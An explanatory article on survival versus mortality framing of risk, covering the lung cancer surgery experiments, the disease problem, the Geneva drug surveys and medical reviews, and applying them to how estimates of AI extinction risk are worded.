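# Survival and mortality framing of the chance of catastrophe

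## What does it mean to state the same risk as survival or as death?

A speaker can state many risks either as the share of people who live or as the share who die. Psychologists of judgment and decision-making study this choice, called survival and mortality framing, to learn whether listeners judge the risk differently depending on which version they hear. If 10 in every 100 patients do not survive an operation, the surgeon can truthfully tell the next patient about a 10 percent chance of death or a 90 percent chance of survival. Similarly, a researcher who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction can warn of a 10 percent chance of extinction or speak of a 90 percent chance that humanity survives.

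The two sentences describe the same odds, so the reasons to expect listeners to react differently are psychological. "Die" and "survive" have very different associations, and a listener may react to the word before weighing the number. People also tend to compare an outcome with a reference point and feel it as a gain or a loss. Ninety survivors look good compared with no survivors, while ten deaths look bad compared with no deaths. Much of the medical research goes back to a 1982 study of treatment choices in lung cancer, which included an operation with these odds. There is little direct evidence on AI, so a good deal depends on how well the medical findings apply to it.

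### Frames and complements

A frame is the wording a speaker chooses for a fact that other wording would describe equally well. A survival frame gives the number of people who live or the chance of survival. A mortality frame gives the number who die, the chance of death or, for humanity as a whole, the chance of extinction. A dual frame gives both, as in "90 of 100 patients live and 10 die".

Researchers often use the word "frame" more loosely. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) found no single good definition in the literature, and they distinguish frames in a message from frames in a person's thinking. The distinction matters in practice because a patient who hears "90 percent survive" may think about the 10 percent who die. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, use "decision frame" in the mental sense,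 to mean the decision-maker's own conception of the options and their possible outcomes. They say this conception depends partly on the wording of the problem and partly on the person's norms and habits. An experimenter can therefore change the wording but has to infer how the person conceives of the choice.

Some scholars also use "framing" to mean emphasizing one side of an issue. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, repeats a standard example of this "emphasis framing", in which one politician presents government help for the poor as a humanitarian act and another presents it as a spending problem. These descriptions are not equivalent, so it is not surprising that people respond to them differently. The same is true when one speaker calls AI a threat to the species and another calls it an engine of growth. Different responses to survival and mortality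 frames are puzzling only because the two frames are supposed to state the same fact.

They state the same fact when each number is the complement of the other. The complement of an event is the probability that it does not happen, which is one minus the probability that it does. For the patient:

P(survive) = 1 − P(die)

The same risk can be stated as survival or as death only if exactly one of the two must happen. This holds for a patient over a fixed period, who is either alive or dead at the end of it. Sher and McKenzie note in *Framing Effects and Rationality* (2008) that 20 percent of patients die within five years if and only if 80 percent are alive after five years. "Ninety percent survive the operation" and "ten percent die within a year" are not complements, even though the numbers add up to a hundred, because they cover different periods.

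With AI the condition is easier to break. "AI causes human extinction" and "humanity survives" leave out a third possibility, that humanity dies out from some other cause. Over any given period, the full sum is:

P(humanity survives) = 1 − P(extinction through AI) − P(extinction through another cause)

If the chance of extinction through AI is 10 percent and the chance of extinction through everything else is 1 percent, humanity has an 89 percent chance of survival, not 90. The gap is small with these made-up numbers, but the exact complement of "a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction" is "a 90 percent chance that AI does not cause human extinction", which still mentions extinction. A surgeon can restate a 10 percent chance of death as a 90 percent chance of survival, but a speaker who wants to describe AI risk in terms of survival has to assume that nothing else could cause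 extinction or make a slightly different claim.

If the two statements are equivalent, most theories of rational choice hold that a person should respond to both in the same way, a principle known as description invariance. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman write that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They treat this principle as more basic than the standard theory's other assumptions, several of which theorists had already challenged or dropped. In their earlier article, they make a comparison with eyesight, where the taller of two mountains should not start to look like the shorter one because the viewer has moved.

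People could satisfy the principle by translating every figure into a single form before judging it. A patient who always converted survival rates into death rates would not be affected by which one the surgeon used. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people translate this way effortlessly in vision, where a white circle still looks round and white from a sharp angle in dim light, but do not do so spontaneously with the options they choose between.

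Whether description invariance is the right standard for spoken or written statements is disputed. A listener learns both the number and which frame the speaker chose, and that choice may be a clue to what the speaker thinks. Sher and McKenzie use the term "information leakage" for what a listener can reasonably infer from a speaker's choice between logically equivalent frames. Two logically equivalent statements can therefore give a listener different evidence.

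### Three kinds of framing

By the late 1990s, research on framing had produced mixed results. In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued that much of the confusion arose because experimenters used the name "framing" but defined it differently, and so triggered different psychological processes. They sorted the experiments into types, and later researchers have largely kept their scheme.

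In attribute framing, a speaker describes one feature of one thing in positive or negative terms. The standard example is ground beef labeled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". The choice of label may change how well people think of the beef.

In risky-choice framing, people choose between two options, usually a sure outcome and a gamble. The experimenter describes the options to some participants as gains and to others as losses, which may change how willing they are to take a risk. The standard example is the 600-person disease problem, described below.

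In goal framing, a speaker tries to persuade a listener to do something by describing either the benefit of doing it or the harm of not doing it. Cochrane's *Framing of the health information message in either negative or positive words*, a systematic review of medical trials, gives the example of a doctor who can tell patients either that their survival will be longer if they have a cancer screening test or that it will be shorter if they do not. The two statements describe the results of different acts, so they are not complements in the sense above. A campaigner also chooses between goal frames when arguing either that humanity is safer if governments regulate AI or that it is in more danger if they do not.

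| Kind | What the speaker describes | Example | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute framing | One feature of one thing | "75% lean" or "25% fat" | Evaluation of the thing |
| Risky-choice framing | A choice, usually between a sure outcome and a gamble | The 600-person disease problem | Willingness to take a risk |
| Goal framing | The result of acting or of not acting | Screening lengthens survival, or going without it shortens survival | Persuasiveness of the message |

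### The 600-person disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. They asked the students to imagine that a strange disease from Asia was about to reach the United States, where officials feared 600 deaths and could choose between two programs for fighting it. Much of the literature calls this the Asian disease problem. One group of 152 students read how many people would be saved under each program, while another group of 155 read the same story with the programs described by how many people would die.

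| Program | Wording | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | "200 people will be saved" | 72 percent |
| B | "1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved"; otherwise nobody | 28 percent |
| C | "400 people will die" | 22 percent |
| D | "1/3 probability that nobody will die"; otherwise all 600 | 78 percent |

Programs A and C are the same program described differently, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. The same is true of programs B and D. All four have the same expected result, since a one-third chance of 600 survivors averages out to 200. Yet a large majority chose the certain outcome when they read about lives saved, and a slightly larger majority chose the gamble when they read about deaths.

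Neither majority is odd by itself. A person may quite sensibly prefer 200 certain survivors to a gamble with the same average, or may feel that a chance of saving everyone is worth the risk. The trouble is in the switch. Write u(n) for the value that a person places on n survivors. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a preference for A over B means

u(200) > ⅓ u(600) + ⅔ u(0)

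and a preference for D over C means the same line with the sign turned round. No set of values can satisfy both. Each student saw only one version, so nobody was caught in a contradiction. But if the two groups were alike, the gap between 72 and 22 percent implies that at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman saw the result as an example of a common pattern, in which people avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. "Saved" suggests a reference point of 600 deaths, so each survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests a reference point of 600 living people, so each death is a loss. As Kühberger points out, lives can only be lost in the story itself, so the gain comes from the wording.

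Kühberger describes the pattern as robust across hundreds of investigations, and Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) found it again among 2,058 American adults in *Twin-2K-500*. Its meaning is less settled. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and some researchers doubt that every reader takes A and C to be the same program.

### Why "90 percent survive" is a different case

Sher and McKenzie class survival and mortality rates under attribute framing, along with the beef example. A surgeon who tells a patient that 90 percent survive is describing one feature of one operation, and the wording may change the patient's opinion of that operation. Writers often use the disease problem to explain why a 90 percent survival rate sounds better than a 10 percent death rate, but it is the wrong model because it involves a choice between a sure option and a gamble, which the surgeon's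 statement does not.

In the disease problem, the gamble has the same odds of one-third and two-thirds in both versions, and only the description of the outcomes changes. Switching from "90 percent survive" to "10 percent die" also changes the stated probability from a large number to a small one. This could sway a listener who focuses on the number and mostly ignores the outcome it describes, an effect that can't be observed in the disease problem.

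The direction of the effect can also differ. In the disease problem, positive wording makes people cautious, but in attribute framing it usually makes them think better of whatever is being described, which may be the risky option. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, point out this reversal in research on medical treatments. When patients choose between surgery, which may kill them at once, and a treatment without that immediate danger, survival wording tends to favour surgery, the opposite of what the disease problem would lead one to predict.

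Such a treatment choice is a mixed case. It has two options, as in risky-choice framing, but neither has a certain outcome, and the experimenter describes each by its survival or death rate.

"A 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction" is also an example of attribute framing when the speaker is only describing the risk. It becomes part of a risky choice when someone compares it with an alternative, such as a pause in AI development that would be certain to have an economic cost. Evidence about how people respond to the description alone does not establish how they would respond to the choice, and a strong result from the disease problem only weakly supports a claim about the description.

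### What a p(doom) figure is

People who work on AI risk use the informal term p(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often but not always human extinction. Unlike the surgeon's 10 percent, which summarises what happened to earlier patients, a p(doom) of 10 percent is one person's judgment about something that will happen once or not at all, so no record of past cases can check it. Published figures range from below 0.01 percent to above 99 percent.

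Some people include in "doom" outcomes in which humans live on but permanently lose control of their future. For them, one minus p(doom) is the chance that things turn out tolerably, which is smaller than the chance that humanity survives. A speaker who converts someone else's 10 percent p(doom) into "a 90 percent chance of survival" may have changed the claim as well as the framing.

Patients mostly hear a probability from somebody else, whereas a p(doom) figure usually begins with elicitation, which means asking people to state a probability themselves. An interviewer can frame the question as the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100 or the chance that it survives to 2100, and a person's two answers should add up to 100 percent. If someone puts extinction at 10 percent and survival at 80 percent, either the wording changed one of the answers or the person was thinking of a third outcome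 that neither question mentioned.

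## What did the 1982 lung cancer study find, and does it hold up?

The 90 and 10 percent in the surgeon's example come from an experiment on lung cancer. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked people to imagine that they had the disease and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. The 1,153 respondents were 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. Even the physicians chose as if they were the patient, so the experiment did not test how doctors advise other people. Amos Tversky co-wrote the study, which appeared a year after the article on the disease problem.

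In the best-known version of the task, respondents read how many of 100 people were alive, or how many had died, at three points after each treatment.

| Time | Alive after surgery | Alive after radiation | Dead after surgery | Dead after radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 77 | 32 | 23 |
| Five years | 34 | 22 | 66 | 78 |

The deaths are cumulative, so the 32 people who have died one year after surgery include the 10 who died during treatment. Surgery has 10 fewer survivors than radiation at the end of treatment and 9 fewer at one year, but 12 more at five years. If deaths fall evenly between those dates, the average patient lives about 2.8 of the first five years after surgery and 2.9 after radiation, so surgery's whole advantage in average survival time comes after the fifth year. Radiation is a sensible choice for someone who cares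 most about the next year or two, as surgery is for someone who hopes for a long life. It is less clear why the wording should affect the choice.

McNeil and colleagues also varied whether respondents saw the names of the treatments and whether they saw life expectancies or cumulative figures. In all three groups, surgery was more popular when respondents knew which treatment it was, when they saw life expectancies, and when they read about the chance of living instead of the chance of dying. The result for life expectancy makes sense, because an average lifespan includes the later years, when surgery does best. The result for names suggests that people chose partly on their own beliefs about surgery and radiation.

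Later accounts of the study give two pairs of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1986 that 18 percent of 247 respondents chose radiation in the survival frame and 44 percent of 336 chose it in the mortality frame, so the share choosing surgery fell from 82 to 56 percent. Macchi and Zulato give a smaller overall drop, from 75 to 58 percent, as does Woodhead's 2006 master's thesis, *Debiasing the framing effect in younger and older adults' medical decision making*. Tversky and Kahneman's 583 respondents are only about half of the study's total, and the problem they print names both treatments and uses cumulative figures. The 75 and 58 percent probably also include people who saw unnamed treatments or life expectancies.

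On either count, most people chose surgery in both frames, a milder result than in the disease problem, where the majority choice changed with the wording. Even so, a drop of 17 to 26 points implies that the wording would change the choice of at least one person in six.

Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than for clinic patients, though they do not give separate percentages for the three groups. But in a later study, *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski gave 190 physicians and 145 psychology students a version that combined cumulative figures with life expectancies, and only the students showed the effect.

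### The popular version

Many people know a much shorter version of the experiment. In *Puzzle*, a teaching page from a statistics education site, 84 percent of one group of surgeons choose surgery when told that "the one-month survival rate is 90%", but only 50 percent of another group do when told that there is 10 percent mortality in the first month. The page credits the experiment to Tversky and the story to Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a 2025 review of research on emergency medicine, uses the same pair of statements as its example of framing.

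The percentages in *Puzzle* are plausible for the physicians in the original study. The drop of 34 points is larger than the 26 points that Tversky and Kahneman give for all groups together, which is consistent with their remark that the effect was no smaller among physicians. *Puzzle* describes the experiment less accurately, calling it a thought experiment although hundreds of physicians answered the questions. It also describes the physicians as surgeons, who might well favor surgery anyway, and replaces "the post-operative period" with one month.

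The biggest change is that the popular version keeps only one number. Respondents who saw the cumulative figures had six to consider, three for each treatment. In the mortality frame, they read about 66 and 78 deaths as well as 10, and any of these numbers could have influenced their choice. McNeil and colleagues thought the immediate risk was responsible. According to Macchi and Zulato, McNeil's team believed that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. Tversky and Kahneman offer the same explanation. This guess is reasonable, but the experiment changed all six numbers at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

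### Do readers add up the deaths?

Macchi and Zulato, psychologists at the University of Milano-Bicocca, suspected that many people simply misunderstand the mortality version. Their argument starts from the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect a speaker to be relevant and to avoid repetition. Someone who reads of 10 deaths during treatment, 32 after one year and 66 after five may therefore assume that each number is new. Instead of counting the first 10 deaths among the 32, this reader adds them together:

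Surgery: 10 + 32 + 66 = 108

Radiation: 0 + 23 + 78 = 101

The correct five-year totals are 66 deaths with surgery and 78 with radiation. The mistake produces more deaths than there are patients and reverses the comparison, so that more people seem to die within five years after surgery than after radiation. Surgery is also more dangerous during treatment, so a reader who makes this mistake has no reason to choose it. The survival version is much harder to misread, because the numbers get smaller over time and the 68 people alive after one year are plainly some of the 90 who survived treatment.

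If Macchi and Zulato are right, many people in the mortality group had the facts wrong and chose sensibly given what they believed, so the two groups were not reacting differently to the same facts.

They tested this idea in three studies. In the first, they gave an Italian version of the original task to 150 students, 50 each from medicine, statistics and other subjects. In the survival frame, 81.3 percent chose surgery, compared with only 20.0 percent in the mortality frame. All three groups showed the effect. It was strongest among the statistics students, although with only 50 students per group that ordering could be chance. Several participants in the mortality frame complained that something was wrong with the arithmetic. One worked out the totals of 108 and 101 and objected that this was impossible with 100 patients, but still chose radiation.

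For the second study, with 180 students, Macchi and Zulato wrote an additive version of the mortality frame, in which 10 people die during surgery, "22 more" have died by one year and "34 more" by five years. A reader who adds these numbers gets the correct total, 66. The radiation figures became 0, then 23, then 55 more, which add up to 78. The researchers also added "of these" to the survival frame to show that each group of survivors was part of the one before. The framing effect was again large among the half of the students who saw the original cumulative wording, but it almost disappeared among those who saw the new wording.

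The third study used only the mortality frame. Macchi and Zulato recruited 430 Italians online and gave them the cumulative wording, the additive wording, or an interval wording that stated how many people died in each period, such as "between treatment and 1 year".

| Study | Wording | Chose surgery, survival frame | Chose surgery, mortality frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cumulative | 81.3 percent | 20.0 percent |
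| Second | Cumulative | 64.4 percent | 22.2 percent |
| Second | Additive | 73.3 percent | 71.1 percent |
| Third | Cumulative | Not tested | 17.0 percent |
| Third | Additive | Not tested | 68.5 percent |
| Third | Interval | Not tested | 59.1 percent |

The researchers also asked participants in the third study whether the numbers in the problem were correct. With the cumulative wording, 51.8 percent said the numbers were wrong, compared with 11.4 percent for the additive wording and 10.7 percent for the interval wording. Everyone was asked this question, so any suspicion it might have raised can't explain such a large difference between the groups.

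Of the 117 people who chose radiation after reading the cumulative wording, 53 explained their choice by saying that radiation was better in the long term. This is false, but it is what someone would believe after adding up the deaths.

### How much does the misreading explain?

Cumulative death figures almost certainly confuse many readers, but it is harder to say how much of the original effect this confusion explains. In the Italian studies, only about a fifth of participants chose surgery after reading the cumulative mortality figures, whereas more than half did in 1982. Either fewer of the original respondents misread the numbers, or they had other reasons to choose surgery. Even a minority who added up the deaths could have produced the entire original effect, but the Italian results cannot show how large that minority was.

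Something besides misreading may also have influenced the answers in the third study. Of the 141 people who saw the cumulative wording, about 73 said the numbers were wrong and 68 accepted them. Even if everyone who rejected the numbers chose radiation, so did at least 44 of the 68 who accepted them, or 65 percent. With the additive wording, only 32 percent of participants chose radiation. Macchi and Zulato point out that some people may have added up the deaths without noticing that the total was impossible. If so, the question about correctness failed to identify many of the people who misread the problem. Otherwise, something else led many who accepted the numbers to prefer radiation.

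The additive wording also changes the comparison readers see. In the cumulative version, the last pair of numbers is 66 deaths after surgery and 78 after radiation, a difference of 12. In the additive version, it is 34 and 55, a difference of 21. A reader who looks mainly at the last pair will think better of surgery in the additive version, even if they would have understood the cumulative one. The survival frame kept its original numbers, so this change could have closed the gap between the frames by making surgery more attractive in the mortality frame. A cleaner test would keep the cumulative numbers and explain them, for instance by writing that 32 people have died by one year, "including the 10 who died during treatment".

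The second study is also too small to establish that the gap disappears with the additive wording. With that wording, 33 of 45 students chose surgery in the survival frame and 32 of 45 did in the mortality frame. The difference is about 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 18 points in either direction. This rules out a gap as large as the 42 points the same study found with the cumulative wording, but not one of 17 points, the overall figure for the 1982 experiment.

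The participants were also not much like the original ones. The first two studies used students at a single university, and women made up 80 percent of the online sample in the third. The third study had no survival frame, so it shows that the interval wording makes surgery more popular than the cumulative wording does, but not whether it removes the framing effect. Macchi and Zulato acknowledge this limitation and describe their account as one possible interpretation, since people may make up a reason for a choice after making it.

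### What happens when people cannot add up the deaths?

Researchers had already tested the interval wording with both frames, with conflicting results. In a 1987 master's thesis, Tengs ran two experiments, with 123 and 68 participants, and showed each person both frames. The framing effect appeared with cumulative figures but, according to Macchi and Zulato, not with intervals. When the interval version used the mortality frame, 62 percent chose surgery, close to the 59.1 percent in Macchi and Zulato's third study.

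Other studies did find an effect with intervals. Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 undergraduates three versions of the treatment choice, and the frame affected two of them. Macchi and Zulato report that the effect extended to the interval wording, and suggest that differences in sample size and procedure may explain the disagreement with Tengs. Almashat and colleagues mainly wanted to learn how to remove the effect, and it disappeared in both versions when students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. Making the list might correct a misunderstanding of the figures, but it might equally make people think about survival and death together, so this result does not show what caused the effect.

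Woodhead tested younger adults with an average age of about 19 and older adults with an average age of about 77. The results for participants who did not list advantages and disadvantages do not fit the misreading account well. With the interval wording, 13 of 16 younger adults chose surgery in the survival frame, compared with 7 of 16 in the mortality frame. Among older adults, 10 of 14 chose it in the survival frame, compared with 4 of 14 in the mortality frame. With the cumulative wording, the older adults showed no effect, and just over half chose surgery in each frame. If adding up cumulative deaths were the only cause of the effect, the older adults should have shown it with the cumulative wording and not with the interval wording.

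The groups are very small, so one or two different answers would change the result. All of Woodhead's participants also read the cumulative version first, so confusion from that version could have carried over to the next. Still, Woodhead describes a 2001 study by McKee in which younger and older adults showed the effect across different kinds of figures. That finding is also hard to explain by cumulative numbers alone.

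A further experiment is easier to reconcile with the misreading account. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and mortality figures chose surgery more often than people who saw only mortality figures. A reader who sees that 68 people are alive after one year will probably realize that 32 is the total number of deaths so far. But the survival figures may also make the option sound less frightening, which would produce the same result even if people had understood the mortality figures from the start.

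The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that people misunderstand the numbers when a problem gives cumulative deaths, which enlarges the framing effect but is not its only cause. This explanation is tentative because the evidence for a framing effect beyond this misunderstanding comes largely from small student samples, and the evidence against one comes from a single comparison of 90 students.

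Studies on both sides of the dispute are also limited because participants were imagining their illness. In Woodhead's thesis, older adults who knew someone with cancer, or who had given or received care, were less likely to show the effect. A 2011 study by Woodhead, included in the systematic review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, similarly found that the survival frame made surgery more popular among people who relied on the figures in the problem rather than their own experience. Patients who have watched a relative go through surgery may give less weight to the figures, however a doctor words them.

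### What this means for "10 percent die"

When a surgeon tells a patient that "10 percent die", the patient has no other number to add to it, so Macchi and Zulato's explanation cannot apply. Their results are therefore not evidence that the wording of such a statement makes no difference, but they do weaken the usual evidence that it does. Respondents in the 1982 experiment, which people cite to show that "10 percent die" sounds worse than "90 percent survive", never judged those statements by themselves. They compared two treatments over five years, and some of them may have got the comparison wrong.

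Experiments with a single figure provide more direct evidence. In *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation*, participants thought better of a drug when they read that 70 of 100 patients improved than when they read its failure rate. They didn't have to add up a series of numbers or compare two treatments. This supports the idea that wording affects how people judge a simple medical statement, as in the ground beef example. However, the outcome was improvement, not survival, and participants rated the drug but did not choose a treatment.

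"A 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction" is also a single number, so the misreading gives no reason to expect people to ignore its wording. Readers could make the same mistake if a forecaster gave figures for several dates. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of extinction through AI at 2 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2040 and 10 percent by 2100. These made-up figures are cumulative, like the deaths in the lung cancer problem, so a reader who added them would get 17 percent instead of 10. The evidence that people make this mistake comes only from the medical studies, but a forecaster could easily guard against it by writing "10 percent by 2100, including the 5 percent by 2040".

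## Are physicians less affected than patients, and how large is the effect?

Studies of the lung cancer problem had conflicting results on whether wording affects doctors less than patients. One might expect a smaller effect on doctors, who should easily work out that 4 percent of patients die when they read that 96 percent survive. Two surveys in Geneva allow a better comparison because the researchers asked large numbers of doctors and patients almost the same question.

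### One drug trial, described four ways

The researchers wrote to all practicing clinicians in the canton of Geneva and to adults who had recently gone home from hospital. In all, 1,431 doctors and 1,121 patients answered a question about an imaginary trial comparing a new drug with an old one for a viral disease. The new drug saved more lives but caused more digestive side effects.

Each person received one randomly chosen description of the results. In the survival version, 96 percent of patients survived with the new drug and 94 percent with the old one. In the mortality version, 4 percent died with the new drug and 6 percent with the old one. Another version gave only the relative reduction in mortality, one third, and the fullest version gave all three. The table shows how many people then rated the new drug as somewhat or clearly better.

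| What people read | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, 96 against 94 percent | 51.8 percent | 51.7 percent |
| Mortality, 4 against 6 percent | 68.3 percent | 66.8 percent |
| Relative reduction of one third | 93.8 percent | 89.3 percent |
| All three | 69.8 percent | 71.2 percent |

Switching from survival to mortality raised the drug's approval by 16.5 points among doctors and 15.1 points among patients. Doctors and patients did not differ significantly in any version, although the researchers had expected doctors to do better, partly because they should be able to deduce the number of deaths from the number of survivors. With groups of this size, the surveys could have missed a true effect on doctors that was about 10 points smaller than the effect on patients. But the switch clearly affected doctors, and neither their age nor their specialty made a detectable difference.

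The patients who answered may also have been unusually comfortable with numbers. About a fifth of those who returned the questionnaire left this question blank, and older and less educated patients did so most often. If those who skipped it would have been more easily swayed by the framing, the surveys understate the difference between patients and physicians.

The relative reduction had a much bigger effect than the choice between survival and mortality, but it isn't an equivalent description because it leaves out the baseline risk. A drug that cuts deaths from 6 in 100 to 4 in 100 reduces mortality by a third, and so does one that cuts them from 6 in a million to 4 in a million.

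Of the single formats, mortality percentages produced answers closest to those of fully informed people, and the difference was not statistically significant in either group. The researchers treated the fully informed answers as the best available approximation to a considered opinion. By that standard, survival percentages made people too pessimistic about the drug, and the relative reduction made them far too optimistic.

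This standard is open to question, since two of the three statements in the full version were about mortality. The fully informed groups' results also look much like a simple average of the three single formats, which is 71.3 percent for doctors and 69.3 percent for patients, within two points of the actual figures. People who saw all three statements may have thought harder about the drug, or they may just have mixed three impressions. If they mixed them, a different selection of statements would have made a different format look the least biased.

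### Which option the mortality frame favors

Mortality wording made surgery less popular in the lung cancer problem but made the new drug more popular in Geneva. Both results fit the rule that mortality wording makes differences in deaths seem larger. It therefore counts against an option with more deaths than the alternative, as surgery has during treatment, and in favor of an option with fewer, as the new drug has.

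The arithmetic is simple. The two drugs differ by two percentage points in either frame, but the proportions are very different:

Deaths: 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

Survivors: 96 ÷ 94 ≈ 1.02

The old drug has 50 percent more deaths than the new one, while the new drug has only about 2 percent more survivors. A further result from Geneva suggests that these proportions matter more than the word "death". Some doctors read that the new drug extended survival by 50 percent, which follows from the same figures if patients die at a steady rate. About 90 percent of them rated the new drug as better, although the statement mentioned only survival.

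If people do respond to proportions, the rule should hold only while fewer than half of patients die. When most patients die, the survival frame has the larger ratio. In the lung cancer problem, 78 patients die within five years of radiation for every 66 who die within five years of surgery, a ratio of about 1.2. But 34 survive five years after surgery for every 22 who do after radiation, a ratio of about 1.5. Survival wording would then draw attention to surgery's long-term advantage and mortality wording to its immediate danger, and both would shift choices in the direction that McNeil and colleagues observed.

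Studies of cancer treatment fit both halves of the rule. Tang and Chooi (2021), in *A systematic review of the effects of positive versus negative framing*, examined 12 of them and found that positive wording made people prefer surgery, while negative wording made them prefer adjuvant therapy. Adjuvant therapy is additional treatment, such as chemotherapy after an operation, which doctors give to reduce the risk that the cancer returns. As with the drug in Geneva, the reason to accept it is to prevent a bad outcome.

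The rule also fits a survey of American physicians by Blumenthal-Barby, Bui and Krieger (2014), *Framing Effects on Physicians’ Judgment and Decision Making*. One question was about removing a healthy breast to prevent a second cancer. When the question described the effect on mortality, 63.7 percent of the physicians recommended the operation, compared with 45.8 percent when it described the effect on survival. So mortality wording made people less favorable to an operation whose main drawback was immediate deaths, but more favorable to one meant to prevent later deaths.

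One of at least two exceptions is a 1989 experiment by O'Connor, included in *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*. In it, 129 healthy volunteers and 154 cancer patients considered a toxic treatment with better survival and a milder one with worse survival. Mortality wording made the more effective treatment less desirable, the opposite of what the rule predicts. The participants saw a range of survival probabilities, so part of the explanation may be that the ratios reverse when survival is low. Talk of death might also have made people less willing to tolerate severe side effects.

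The other exception involves graphs. Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002) studied how people respond to curves of survival and mortality over time in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*. He and colleagues (2014) report that people who saw only mortality curves were less likely to prefer preventive surgery than those who saw survival curves or both. If the surgery reduces deaths, the rule predicts the opposite. A rising curve of cumulative deaths may be as easy to misread as the cumulative figures in the lung cancer problem, although this is a guess. The rule is best seen as a good first prediction for simple comparisons of two percentages.

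All this evidence is medical, but the same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a safety measure would lower the chance that AI causes human extinction from 10 to 8 percent. In the mortality frame, the risk is 1.25 times as high without the measure as with it. In the complementary frame, the measure raises the chance that AI does not cause extinction from 90 to 92 percent, a ratio of about 1.02. If people treat such figures as they treated those for the drug in Geneva, the measure will seem more worthwhile in the mortality frame. A plan to speed up AI development that raised the risk from 8 to 10 percent would likewise seem worse in that frame. An advocate of either policy could therefore choose the frame that favors it while giving only accurate numbers.

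### Does medical training help?

By 1999, researchers had run only a few randomized trials of framing with doctors. A review that year found 12 articles, many with serious weaknesses in their methods, and only four compared positive and negative wording. Doctors generally viewed a treatment most favorably when they read about gains or relative reductions in risk. The finding about gains seems to conflict with the later result from Geneva, where survival wording produced the least enthusiasm, but the review covered several kinds of decision, and the direction of the effect depends on what a treatment does.

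The same review identified factors that reduced the effect of framing, including clinical experience, the cost of the treatment, the risk of causing harm and doctors' existing opinions. This suggests that experience may protect doctors mainly by giving them other reasons to choose. A surgeon who has performed an operation hundreds of times already has a view of it before reading any percentage, but may be as easily swayed as a patient by the results for an unfamiliar drug. Differences in familiarity could help explain why Roswarski found no effect among physicians and the Geneva researchers found a substantial one, though nobody has tested this directly.

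The American survey is weaker evidence about doctors in general than its percentages suggest, because only 159 of the 5,000 general internists invited (about 3 percent) completed the questions. With roughly 80 people in each group, the 18-point difference in recommendations for breast removal has a margin of error of about 15 points. Other wording changes also affected these physicians. For instance, 41.7 percent preferred one preventive cancer drug, raloxifene, to another, tamoxifen, when they read about the benefits and risks as gains, compared with 26.6 percent when they read about them as losses.

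*Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports an experiment in Argentina in which researchers taught medical students and young doctors the ideas behind several framing problems. Before the training, the students showed the usual pattern in the 600-person disease problem. After learning about probability, they showed the reverse pattern, which means the wording still affected their choices. They may have learned to distrust their first answer without learning to treat the two versions alike.

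Doctors do seem to have an advantage when they estimate a risk themselves. In *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers*, researchers asked doctors of real intensive care patients, and the people making decisions on those patients' behalf, for the probability that the patient would survive or would die in hospital. They scored how well the answers separated patients who lived from those who died, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

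| Who made the prediction | Asked about surviving | Asked about dying |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate decision-makers | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Residents | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Senior physicians | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The surrogates did better than chance only when asked about survival. Perhaps people find it hard to think clearly about the death of someone they love, which would not affect a doctor in the same way. However, the plausible ranges for the surrogates' two scores overlap considerably, so the difference could be due to chance. The score also measures only whether people ranked the patients correctly, not whether their estimates for survival and death added up to 100 percent.

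### Why the reviews seem to disagree

A 2003 review of framing and patients' treatment decisions gives the clearest estimate of a large effect. It combined 40 experiments from 37 articles, most of them about treatments and the rest about immunization or other health behavior. People were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery in the survival frame as in the mortality frame (95 percent confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 people would choose surgery after reading about deaths, about 75 would choose it after reading about survivors. Tversky and Kahneman's percentages for the lung cancer problem, 82 and 56, give a similar ratio of 1.46.

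The effect was less convincing in good-quality experiments and in those that examined actual decisions, though it did not vanish. It was also less obvious for immunization and health behavior than for treatments. The figure of 1.51 is a precise average, but most of the experiments behind it asked people to imagine a choice, and some were of poor quality.

Cochrane's review, which covered 35 studies of 16,342 people, seems to contradict this result. The reviewers concluded that framing may have "little if any consistent effect" on what health consumers do. Medical Xpress' *Behavior of people faced with health-care choices* (2011) covered the review's release in December 2011, and the journal record for *Framing of health information messages* (2011) gives the same year, although the Cochrane website gives 2021. The reviewers searched for studies only up to October 2007, so the review is not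 recent evidence against the effect.

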